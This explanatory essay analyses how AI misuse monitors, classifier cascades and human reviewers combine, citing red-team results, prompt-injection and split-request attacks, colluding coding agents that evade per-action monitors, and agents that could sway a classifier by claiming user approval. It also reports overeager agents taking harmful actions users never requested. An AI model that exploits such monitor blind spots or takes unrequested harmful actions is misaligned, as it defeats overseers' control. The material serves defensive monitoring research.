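Suppose a user has two code branches, "test" and "release", and asks an agent to delete one of them. The session is harmless if the agent deletes the branch the user named and harmful if it deletes the other. If users name both branches equally often, and the agent is equally likely to make a mistake whichever one they name, then each request is as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones, and so is each deletion. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a monitor that sees only the request or only the deletion can do no better than guess. Joint scoring doesn't help, because adding two uninformative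 scores gives another uninformative score. A monitor that reads the request and the deletion together gets every case right by checking whether the branches match.

Real cases are usually less extreme, but the same problem arises at several points in a record. The reply "about twice that amount" could refer to flour or to a toxin, depending on the request. Opening a customer database and uploading a file to a public website are both ordinary actions, unless the uploaded file came from the database. An agent can also hand part of its work to a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions. The subagent's task may look reasonable to a monitor that doesn't know what the user wanted.

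### One classifier for request and reply

Anthropic tested the effect of judging requests and replies together by paying people to try to get past two versions of its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the older version as a pair of classifiers, one that reads the request and one that reads the reply without the request. The newer version has a single exchange classifier that reads the request first, then checks each piece of the reply as the model writes it, in the context of the whole conversation. This took no special training because Anthropic's existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

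The testers looked for a single attack that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
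| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find those attacks | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Share of production queries refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate was about half that of the older system, but the counts are small. It received 24.5% of all the queries. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier, and the probability of finding two or fewer there would be

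Σ C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25, summed over k = 0, 1, 2.

A split this favourable would therefore arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.05 to 2.1, so the exchange classifier could be far less vulnerable than the older system or twice as vulnerable. This calculation assumes the vulnerabilities are independent, so the evidence is even weaker if some testers found several related ones.

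The discovery times add little evidence because the 27 hours is an average over four attacks, the 100 hours comes from a single attack, and the testers reported the times themselves. The four-to-one split is also close to the 3.8 to 1.2 expected from the number of queries.

The two systems also guarded different models: the older one guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer one Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. The difference in classifier size is a more serious complication. The exchange classifier is a larger model than the old output classifier, which is why it takes 50% more compute. Part of any improvement could come from having a stronger model read the replies, whether or not it also sees the requests.

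The exchange classifier refused about half as many production queries, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain its lower vulnerability rate. Two later Anthropic systems that also judge whole exchanges had vulnerability rates no higher than this, although Anthropic changed other parts of those systems too.

### One action or the whole session

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors that read a single message with monitors that read that message and everything before it. It used about 6,200 agent transcripts, with two kinds of attack. In one, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless. In the other, called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The table shows the share of harmful transcripts each monitor caught when false alarms were limited to 10% of harmless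 transcripts.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split requests caught | Planted instructions caught |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| Conversation so far | The intent of the tasks together | 95.6% | No usable threshold |
| Conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 99.7% |

Reading the whole conversation cut the miss rate on split requests from 21.6% to about 5%. On planted instructions, the result depended on what Pramod and colleagues asked the monitor to judge. When it judged overall intent, it raised false alarms on at least 63% of harmless transcripts at any threshold. Those transcripts also contained planted instructions, which the agent had ignored, so signs of an attack appeared in both harmful and harmless transcripts. A company might want to know about failed attacks, but it would have no reason to block an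 agent that had resisted one.

Even the best monitors often flagged split requests at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm. The monitor that read the conversation and judged the current action gave timely flags in only 43% of split-request transcripts, compared with 95% of those with planted instructions. Most of the badly timed flags were too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. *StepSafe* (2026) notes that existing training datasets mostly label a whole session as safe or unsafe, which doesn't teach a monitor which step justified intervening or which earlier evidence mattered.

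The language model Gemma 4 wrote the agents' side of the transcripts, simulated the tools, and served as the monitor for the figures in the table. Pramod and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with other models. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the results don't show how well the monitors would work against someone trying to fool them.

A monitor can benefit from earlier steps without rereading all of them. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a monitor that judged each turn alone and caught none of the dangerous turns in 95 multi-step sessions. Its developers then added a running record of the information exposed so far, the permissions the agent had gathered, its repeated unsafe attempts and its total costs. With this record, the monitor caught all 95 and raised no false alarms on 25 harmless sessions. However, the developers wrote the sessions themselves, and 25 harmless sessions are too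 few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 14%.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports tests in which two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. Nothing in their short-session results predicted this. A company that plans to show a monitor whole sessions should therefore test it on sessions of realistic length.

The record may also have to cover more than one agent. In *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), several coding agents worked in the same codebase. A single compromised agent succeeded in 72% of attacks without a defence, and in 12% with either a monitor that judged each action separately or a "guardian" that kept a history. Two colluding agents succeeded in 30% of attacks without a defence, 30% with the monitor and 34% with the guardian.

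Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless on their own. The confidence intervals are wide (19% to 44% for the monitor's 30%), so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The monitor was also a small model, GPT-5 Nano, and a stronger one might detect more.

### Working from another stage's summary

A stage can also lose information when it reads an earlier stage's summary instead of the original record. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured this loss with mathematics problems. Their main pipeline makes four calls to the same language model, starting with one that lists the quantities in the problem and what it asks for. In the strict version, each later stage sees only the previous stage's output. In the full version, each later stage also sees the original problem. The model, instructions and output limit stay the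 same, so the loss from hiding the problem is

tax = accuracy (full) − accuracy (strict).

The largest loss in the main tests was 40.5 percentage points, for Gemma 3 12B, which solved 55.5% of the problems in the full version and 15.0% in the strict version. A single call that did the whole job solved 79.5%, so splitting the work reduced accuracy even when every stage had access to the problem. The tests covered 21 models and two sets of problems, MATH-500 and GSM-Hard. Of the 20 models that ran the four-stage pipeline, 17 had a clear loss on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard.

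The full version also gives the model more text, which might itself help. To test this, Bu and colleagues added a placebo, a copy of the problem with the same layout but all or all but one of its words blanked out. Accuracy on three models was 0.5 to 1 point lower than with no added text, so the extra length alone didn't help. They ran the placebo only on GSM-Hard, whereas the 40.5-point loss was on MATH-500. Revealing half the words recovered almost nothing, and revealing three-quarters recovered 15% to 40% of the loss.

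The size of the loss depended heavily on what the summary kept. In a three-stage pipeline, Gemma 3 12B's score fell by 36.5 points when the first stage was told to list only the quantities and the question. It fell by 7.0 points when the instruction also included "every relationship stated between them". A summary of an agent's session could have the same fault if it listed the agent's actions but not which request each one answered. In the example of the two branches, that omission would remove the only useful evidence.

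If only one stage can see the original again, it should be a stage after the summary. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline in which the first stage restated the whole problem, the second condensed it and the third had to work from the condensed version. Showing the original to the third stage worked better than showing it to the second for all seven models, on both sets of problems. For Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, showing it to the third stage raised accuracy by 23.5 points, nearly as much as the 25 points gained by showing it to every stage. Showing it to the second stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

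Showing the second stage the original could add little, because that stage already had a full restatement and any extra information still had to pass through its own condensed output. On MATH-500, all seven models did worse when the second stage saw the original than when nothing was done. On GSM-Hard, only three did.

Both sets of problems are mathematical, and one missing relationship can ruin the answer to a mathematics problem. On the one other task that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, though these covered only two models. The 40.5-point loss therefore doesn't predict how large the loss would be in monitoring. Hagag and colleagues did find a loss in coding. In one of their defences, a separate model summarised tool outputs to remove hostile instructions before the agent read them. This lowered the share of software issues that agents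 resolved by 9.2 percentage points, whether or not anyone was attacking.

Passing on only part of the record doesn't always reduce detection much. Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor that used one call to quote relevant passages from the conversation and a second to judge only those quotations. It caught 93.2% of the split-request attacks and 99.5% of the planted-instruction attacks, about as many as a monitor that judged the action using the whole conversation. However, the first call still had to read everything, and quotations keep the original wording, while a summary may not.

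### Checking before the evidence changes form

Another option is to check each stage's output before the next stage transforms it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent after the first sees only the previous one's output.

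Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output. GPT-4o, judging without the true figures, detected 72.0% of the errors there but only 50.9% in the reviewer's output. A wrong cost figure is easy to compare with the filing, but the analyst may turn it into "an 8.3% increase", which a checker would have to work backwards to verify.

They then compared three versions of the chain, using a program that checked the numbers against reference figures.

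| | No check | One check at the end | Check after each hand-off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted errors left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted errors left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

This comparison exaggerates the importance of timing. The check at the end could detect errors, but no agent came after it to correct them, so it could not reduce the share that survived. Its 2.3-point advantage over no check is only eight errors, presumably from variation between runs. A similar program in Singh and Pawar's first experiment detected 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output. A final check that could send the report back for correction would probably have done much better, and a monitor at the end of a chain can at least block the result.

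The first of the three checks caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. If the checks had caught errors independently, their individual rates imply that they would have caught 89% together. Instead, the later checks mostly found errors that the first had already flagged but the next agent had failed to correct. Singh and Pawar's formula for survival multiplies the three miss rates, which assumes independence. It predicts that 10.6% of errors will survive, but 16.2% did.

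The checks rejected a correct figure in only one of 266 interventions, so this kind of error explains little of the lower quality score. In 87 interventions, the next agent dropped an incorrect figure without adding the correct one, which left a gap in the report. The grader also judged only internal consistency, so it gave no credit for replacing an incorrect figure with a correct one.

Monitors rarely have a set of correct answers to compare with, so the 16.2% doesn't apply to them. The more general lesson is to check evidence while a monitor can still verify it. For example, a company that monitors a team of agents could check the agents' commands before another agent describes the work in a report.

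### When a classifier does better with less

The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that more evidence can't make the best possible rule worse. But a real classifier falls short of that rule, and some of the evidence may come from the agent it monitors or from an attacker. Claude Code's auto mode therefore removes the agent's own messages and the results its tools return before its classifier reads the record. The classifier still reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other actions the agent attempts.

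Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that the agent can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user has already approved an action. It also removes tool results, because attackers can plant instructions in files and web pages. A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them. The system therefore covers most of the record, but no single monitor sees all of it.

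Anthropic also tested other choices of context on its set of overeager actions. The classifier did worse when it was also given the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic suspects that a short transcript is easier for the classifier to process, and that the agent's own account is then less likely to sway the verdict. A classifier given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and the set is small, so the differences could be slight or partly due to chance.

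In other tests, monitors coped well with the fuller record. Pramod and colleagues' best monitor for planted instructions also read the tool results, and it caught 99.7% of those attacks. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes a monitor that recognised a covert file transfer partly from the agent's own reflections. An agent that openly follows a malicious user's instructions may reveal the plan in its messages, whereas an overeager agent may write a sincere but mistaken justification. Neither study tested messages written to persuade the monitor, one of the things Anthropic wants to guard against.

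If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, a classifier that doesn't see tool results has no way to determine whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. In some cases, the classifier now blocks an action because evidence is missing. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the command refers to the folder through a variable whose value appeared only in earlier command output. The agent can retry with the actual path written out, which lets the classifier judge the target.

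Anthropic has also given the classifier context that Claude Code gathers itself. Before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the classifier. Before the agent sends code to a repository, Claude Code checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since sending the same code can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.

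Anthropic made its classifier more resistant to Apollo Research's attacks mainly by adding context of this kind. On a held-out set of attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The classifier had done worse when given the agent's messages and tool results. The new context probably helped because it was short, relevant to the decision and hard for the agent or an attacker to slant.

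Context can also disappear during a long session. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks the agent from sending code to the shared repository, even where the default rules would allow it. But the classifier finds that instruction by rereading the transcript at every check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code compacts a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends that users who need a firm guarantee set a deny rule, which Claude Code stores outside the conversation.

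### Hand-offs to subagents

Delegation can hide what the user asked for from the classifier. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to tidy up some old branches, and the main agent tells a subagent to delete every branch on the shared server that is more than a month old. In the subagent's session, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. A classifier that sees only that session would treat the deletions as the user's request.

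Auto mode therefore checks a subagent's work at three points:

1. Before the subagent starts, the classifier judges the task while it can still recognise it as the main agent's choice and not the user's request. It can stop the subagent from starting.
2. While the subagent works, its actions go through the classifier under the same rules as the main agent's.
3. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its full history of actions, because planted instructions may have hijacked a subagent that began with a harmless task.

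If the last check finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the subagent's results but still passes them on. The warning may stop the main agent from relying on those results, but it comes too late to prevent the subagent's actions. Only the check before the subagent starts can compare the task with the user's wishes in time to block it.

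## Do the stages miss the same items?

Adding a second monitor with the same miss rate can help a lot or not at all, depending on whether it misses the same items as the first. For example, monitors A and B might each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful items, with 40 items missed by both.

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A catches | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| A misses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

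If both monitors must flag an item to block it, as in a cascade, the pair misses 160 harmful items. If one flag is enough, the pair misses only the 40 that both monitors miss. A developer who tests each monitor alone learns only how many items each one misses, and those totals would be the same with any number of shared misses from 0 to 100.

| Shared misses | Missed if both must flag | Missed if one flag is enough | B's conditional miss rate as second stage |
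|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 (all) | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 40 | 160 | 40 | 6.7% |
| 10 (independent) | 190 | 10 | 10% |
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 11.1% |

Shared misses do no extra harm in a cascade, because once the first stage has cleared an item, it makes no difference whether the second stage would have missed it too. But when either monitor can block an item, shared misses reduce the benefit of adding the second monitor. If B misses everything that A misses, adding B catches no more harmful items than A alone and adds B's false alarms. With 40 shared misses, the correlation between the two monitors' misses is only 0.33, but the pair misses four times as many items as it would if their misses were independent.

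The last column can mislead a company choosing a second stage. A copy of the filter would have a conditional miss rate of zero, because it would flag every harmful item the filter flagged. But it would also repeat all the filter's false alarms, and the main purpose of the second stage is to release those. A cascade therefore needs monitors that raise different false alarms, whereas different misses are what's needed in a system that blocks on any flag.

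### A limit on votes and cascades

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the co-failure rate, β, to set a limit on the accuracy of a group of models. A vote, a cascade or a router (a program that chooses which model answers each query) always returns an answer that at least one model gave, so it is wrong whenever every model is wrong. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, and its largest possible gain over the best single model is that model's error rate minus β. In the example, each monitor misses 10% of harmful items and both miss 4%, so choosing between their verdicts can lower the miss rate by at most six percentage points.

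The limit applies to the monitors' verdicts, not their scores, so joint scoring can recover some shared misses if the monitors scored those items as at least somewhat suspicious.

Developers often measure overlap by the average correlation between pairs of models, but with three or more models that average doesn't determine the co-failure rate. Suppose two groups of three monitors each check 1,000 harmful items. In both groups, every monitor misses 100 items and every pair shares 20 misses. All three monitors can still miss the same 20 items in one group, a co-failure rate of 2%, and have no miss common to all three in the other.

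| Harmful items | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed by all three monitors | 20 | 0 |
| Missed by exactly two | 0 | 60 |
| Missed by exactly one | 240 | 180 |
| Missed by none | 740 | 760 |

The pairwise correlations are 0.11 in both groups. If one flag is enough to block, group 1 misses 20 items and group 2 misses none. In a cascade, group 1 misses 260 and group 2 misses 240. Under a majority vote, group 1 does better, with 20 misses compared with 60 for group 2. To find out which group is better, a company has to count how often each combination of monitors fails together.

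Chen also describes how a shared blind spot limits the value of adding models. Suppose a share π of items defeats every model, and on the rest each of m models errs independently with probability α₀. The co-failure rate is then

β = π + (1 − π)α₀ᵐ.

If π is 2% and α₀ is 8%, each monitor misses 9.8% of harmful items. Two monitors both miss 2.6% of them, three all miss 2.1%, and adding more monitors cannot bring the figure below 2%. If their misses were independent, three monitors with the same individual miss rate would all miss only 0.1%.

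### A blind spot that came from bad grading

In June 2026, Chen reported evidence of a shared blind spot after testing 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of open-ended mathematics problems. All the models got the same 17 of 330 questions wrong (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%, so the models appeared to fail together more often than their pairwise correlations implied.

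Chen withdrew this result in September. According to the updated project page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), an audit traced all 17 cases to errors in the evaluation. Sixteen had defective grading, such as a reference answer of "x=5" in a form that no response could match. The other was a truncated answer. The corrected co-failure rate is 0 out of 330, and similar results for programming and science questions also disappeared. The argument for the 1 − β limit still stands because it doesn't depend on these data.

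The 67 models never all failed on the same question in 330 questions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1%. This is weak evidence about a system with two or three monitors, because 67 models fail together only if none of them finds the answer. The best single model was right on 98.8% of these questions, so even a perfect choice among all 67 for each question would have gained only 1.2 percentage points. That choice is also hard to make. In one of the June experiments, Chen asked a language model to pick the best of 15 models for each question, and it picked the same one every time.

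Wrong labels are a particular problem for measuring shared misses, because when a harmless item is labelled harmful, every monitor that correctly clears it is counted as missing it. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful items independently, so all three miss about 0.1% of them. Now suppose that 1% of the "harmful" items in the test set are really harmless, and that the monitors correctly clear nearly all of these. Each monitor's apparent miss rate rises only from 10% to 10.9%, but the apparent rate of shared misses rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and most of those shared misses are labelling errors.

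A company can check for this by having people read the items that every monitor got wrong, which should be few. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes such an audit, in which experts sorted apparent mistakes into genuine model errors, correct answers that the grader rejected, and defective questions or reference solutions. In monitoring, the equivalent of a defective question might be a policy too vague to settle whether a request is harmful.

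### Judges that repeat each other's errors

Language models that grade text seem to share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. About half of these shared errors came from judges answering "contradiction" too readily, which suggests a common bias, although some of the labels may be debatable.

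The "two effective votes" come from a formula for the number of independent judges that a group is worth. With k judges and an average pairwise correlation of ρ between their errors, it is

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The formula describes how much a group's average verdict gains from extra judges. It can't reveal a blind spot, since the two groups of three monitors above would both count as 2.45 judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a figure of 3.51 for ten judges and reports that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

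A cascade of judges depends more directly on whether the second judge corrects the first judge's mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this with Jev, a cheap model that outputs only a probability for each permitted answer. They compared it with three fast, lower-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgments that people had also made, such as rating an essay's grammar or deciding whether a chatbot's reply met a medical criterion. Jev is built differently from the language models, so one might expect it to make different mistakes.

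Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings (84 in total) and looked up three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%. This baseline is high because it accounts for the judges' common tendencies. For example, if Jev gave an essay a 2 and people gave it a 4, the baseline is how often the language model gives a 2 to other essays that people rated 4 on the same criterion.

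Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Of the 72 errors from sets with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. However, the pattern also appeared with a second cheap model, Perplexity's Decider. The language models repeated 86.5% of its confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

Rao and Callison-Burch then used the recorded verdicts to simulate cascades that kept Jev's confident answers and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. Such a cascade can improve on its second judge only on items that the first judge answers confidently and correctly and the second would have gotten wrong. None of the seven sets had more than 14 such items.

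The gains in accuracy were correspondingly small. When Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold on half the data and tested it on the other half, the best cascade beat the best single judge by 1.5 percentage points. On six of the nine sets in the full comparison, the cascade did worse than the best single judge, by up to 7.3 points. No cascade with these lower-priced models gained more than 2.7 points, even when they tried thresholds chosen using the correct answers, whole-rubric judging and more reasoning effort.

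On seven of the nine sets, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost. Across all nine, the cascade's cost ranged from 6.6% of the model's on chemistry answers to 99.8% on learners' essays, where Jev's confidence gave no indication of whether its answers were right.

Complementary judges don't guarantee a useful cascade either. On the learners' essays, a cascade starting with the Decider beat its second judge alone by 17.4 points, because the Decider was often right where that judge was wrong. But when prompted for its ratings in another format, the Decider on its own was more accurate than the cascade.

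These accuracy figures combine misses with false alarms, and few of the judgments were about safety, so they don't predict a monitor's miss rate. They do suggest that a company that wonders whether its filter clears too much could test the second-stage classifier on a sample of harmful items the filter confidently cleared. If the classifier also clears 96% of them, escalating more items would catch at most 4% of those misses, and the company would do better to look for a different kind of monitor.

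### A probe and a classifier that complement each other

Anthropic found a more useful combination in its work on Constitutional Classifiers++. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, which reads the activations of the model it guards, with two external classifiers, which are separate language models that read the text of the exchange. They tested the monitors on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get dangerous weapons information. They set each monitor's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use.

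The larger external classifier's ranking of the exchanges was less similar to the probe's than to the smaller external classifier's. This was true even though the probe was trained on another text classifier's scores and could easily have inherited the same blind spots. When Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of the probe and the larger classifier, fewer attacks got through than with either alone. This also worked better than averaging the scores of the two external classifiers, which improved only slightly on using either one alone.

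The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges they used for testing, which inflates the results a little, though equal weights did nearly as well. More importantly, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so equal refusal rates on WildChat don't mean equal false-alarm rates for scientists.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar result. A cascade that used a language model only when a probe was uncertain had a lower miss rate than the language model alone, and it used the language model less than 10% of the time. The probe must therefore have caught some harmful items that the language model would have missed, whereas Jev rarely caught items that its second judges would have missed.

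A probe may differ from a text classifier because it uses different evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested monitors that approve payments and found that false evidence led only the monitors that read it to approve a fraud. But low correlation alone is a poor reason to add a monitor, since weak monitors often disagree because they make different mistakes. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 monitors that checked code for sabotage and found that the correlation between two monitors' scores barely predicted how much the pair outperformed its better member. Stronger evidence for Anthropic's probe is that adding it led to fewer successful attacks at the same refusal rate.

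### The weights in the deployed system

Anthropic's production system uses the probe twice. The probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. For those exchanges only, the system calculates a final score,

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

Each z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means even odds, and a higher one means harm is more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.65 − 0.45, or 1.20, and the system blocks the exchange. A cascade that discarded the probe's score would have released it. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is −0.35, and the system releases the exchange.

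The weights are close to equal, so the final score is roughly half the sum of the two logits, and thresholding it works much like thresholding the sum. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, adding is the best rule when the two scores are independent log-likelihood ratios, though nobody has shown that these are. The probe's influence depends on how much its logits vary as well as on its weight of 0.55. If they vary more from one exchange to the next than the classifier's do, the probe has more than 55% of the influence.

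Averaging can't recover a harmful exchange that the probe scores too low to escalate, because the classifier never checks it.

Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in this system in about 198,000 queries. An earlier Anthropic cascade of two external classifiers, without a probe, had five in 569,000. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about half the time. The main evidence for the probe is therefore the result on the fixed set of 7,000 exchanges. An adversary can keep searching for requests that every monitor misses, so a co-failure rate measured on ordinary traffic may not hold under attack.

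## What happens when one of the stages is a person?

A human reviewer may notice things that the classifiers in a chain overlook, but a person's miss rate is less stable than a classifier's. It can depend on how long the person has been working, how often harmful items turn up, and whether the person knows what an earlier stage decided.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of Claude Code's auto mode with the manual approvals it replaces. A research vendor ran a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

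Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These counts give the miss rate under each blocking rule.

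| Rule | Commands missed | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester alone | 910 | 86.4% |
| Auto mode alone | 116 | 11.0% |
| Block if either one blocks | 110 | 10.4% |
| Block only if both block | 916 | 87.0% |

Letting the testers block commands as well would have lowered auto mode's miss rate by only 0.6 percentage points. The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 (5.2%) of the 116 it missed. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

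The 87% doesn't predict what would happen in a cascade where a person confirms each of auto mode's blocks, because the testers didn't know that a classifier had flagged anything. A reviewer who knew would have a reason to look harder, and would probably release far fewer than 800 of the 937 commands.

The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made the product the default. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands, so the study compares misses but not false alarms.

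Evidence from real use is consistent with this but harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one command in a thousand were dangerous. Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may do different work.

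### Fatigue

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue". Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random, so part of the drop could come from differences between testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few.

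Psychologists have studied declines in vigilance since the Second World War. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes how Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Findings like this led to compulsory breaks for airport baggage screeners and for people who examine cervical samples.

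Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then looked for the same decline in 360 specialists reading the mammograms of more than a million women in England, and didn't find it. The share of cancers the specialists caught held steady over 200 cases read without a break. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case. Nearly all the recalls they stopped making were false alarms.

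In a Norwegian study they review, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers detected also fell, by 5%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers in both countries raised their threshold for recalling women as they went on. In England, where readers may have been recalling women on very slight signs, the higher threshold did little harm to detection.

The testers' decline was much steeper than either of these. One likely reason is that mammogram readers are specialists who set their own pace and whose whole job is to find cancer, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a programmer who is trying to do something else. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were presumably just bad, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to a stream of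 small ones.

Tired reviewers may also set up the system to skip their review. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that started this line of research. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

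Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening, where only about 1% of cases had cancer even with these additions. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital's screening.

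Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions differed in more than the base rate, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. But no patient depends on a laboratory reading, so one would expect people to try harder in the clinic. The false alarm rate was also somewhat lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%. That difference could be chance, but it fits a higher threshold there.

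Raising the threshold is the right response for someone who wants to make as few errors as possible. In the earlier example, where harmless scores average 0 and harmful ones 2, such a monitor would flag scores above 1 at a base rate of 50% and miss 16% of harmful items. At a base rate of 1%, it would flag only scores above 3.3 and miss 90%. Minimising total errors is a poor policy when a miss does much more damage than a false alarm, but people seem to drift towards it without deciding to.

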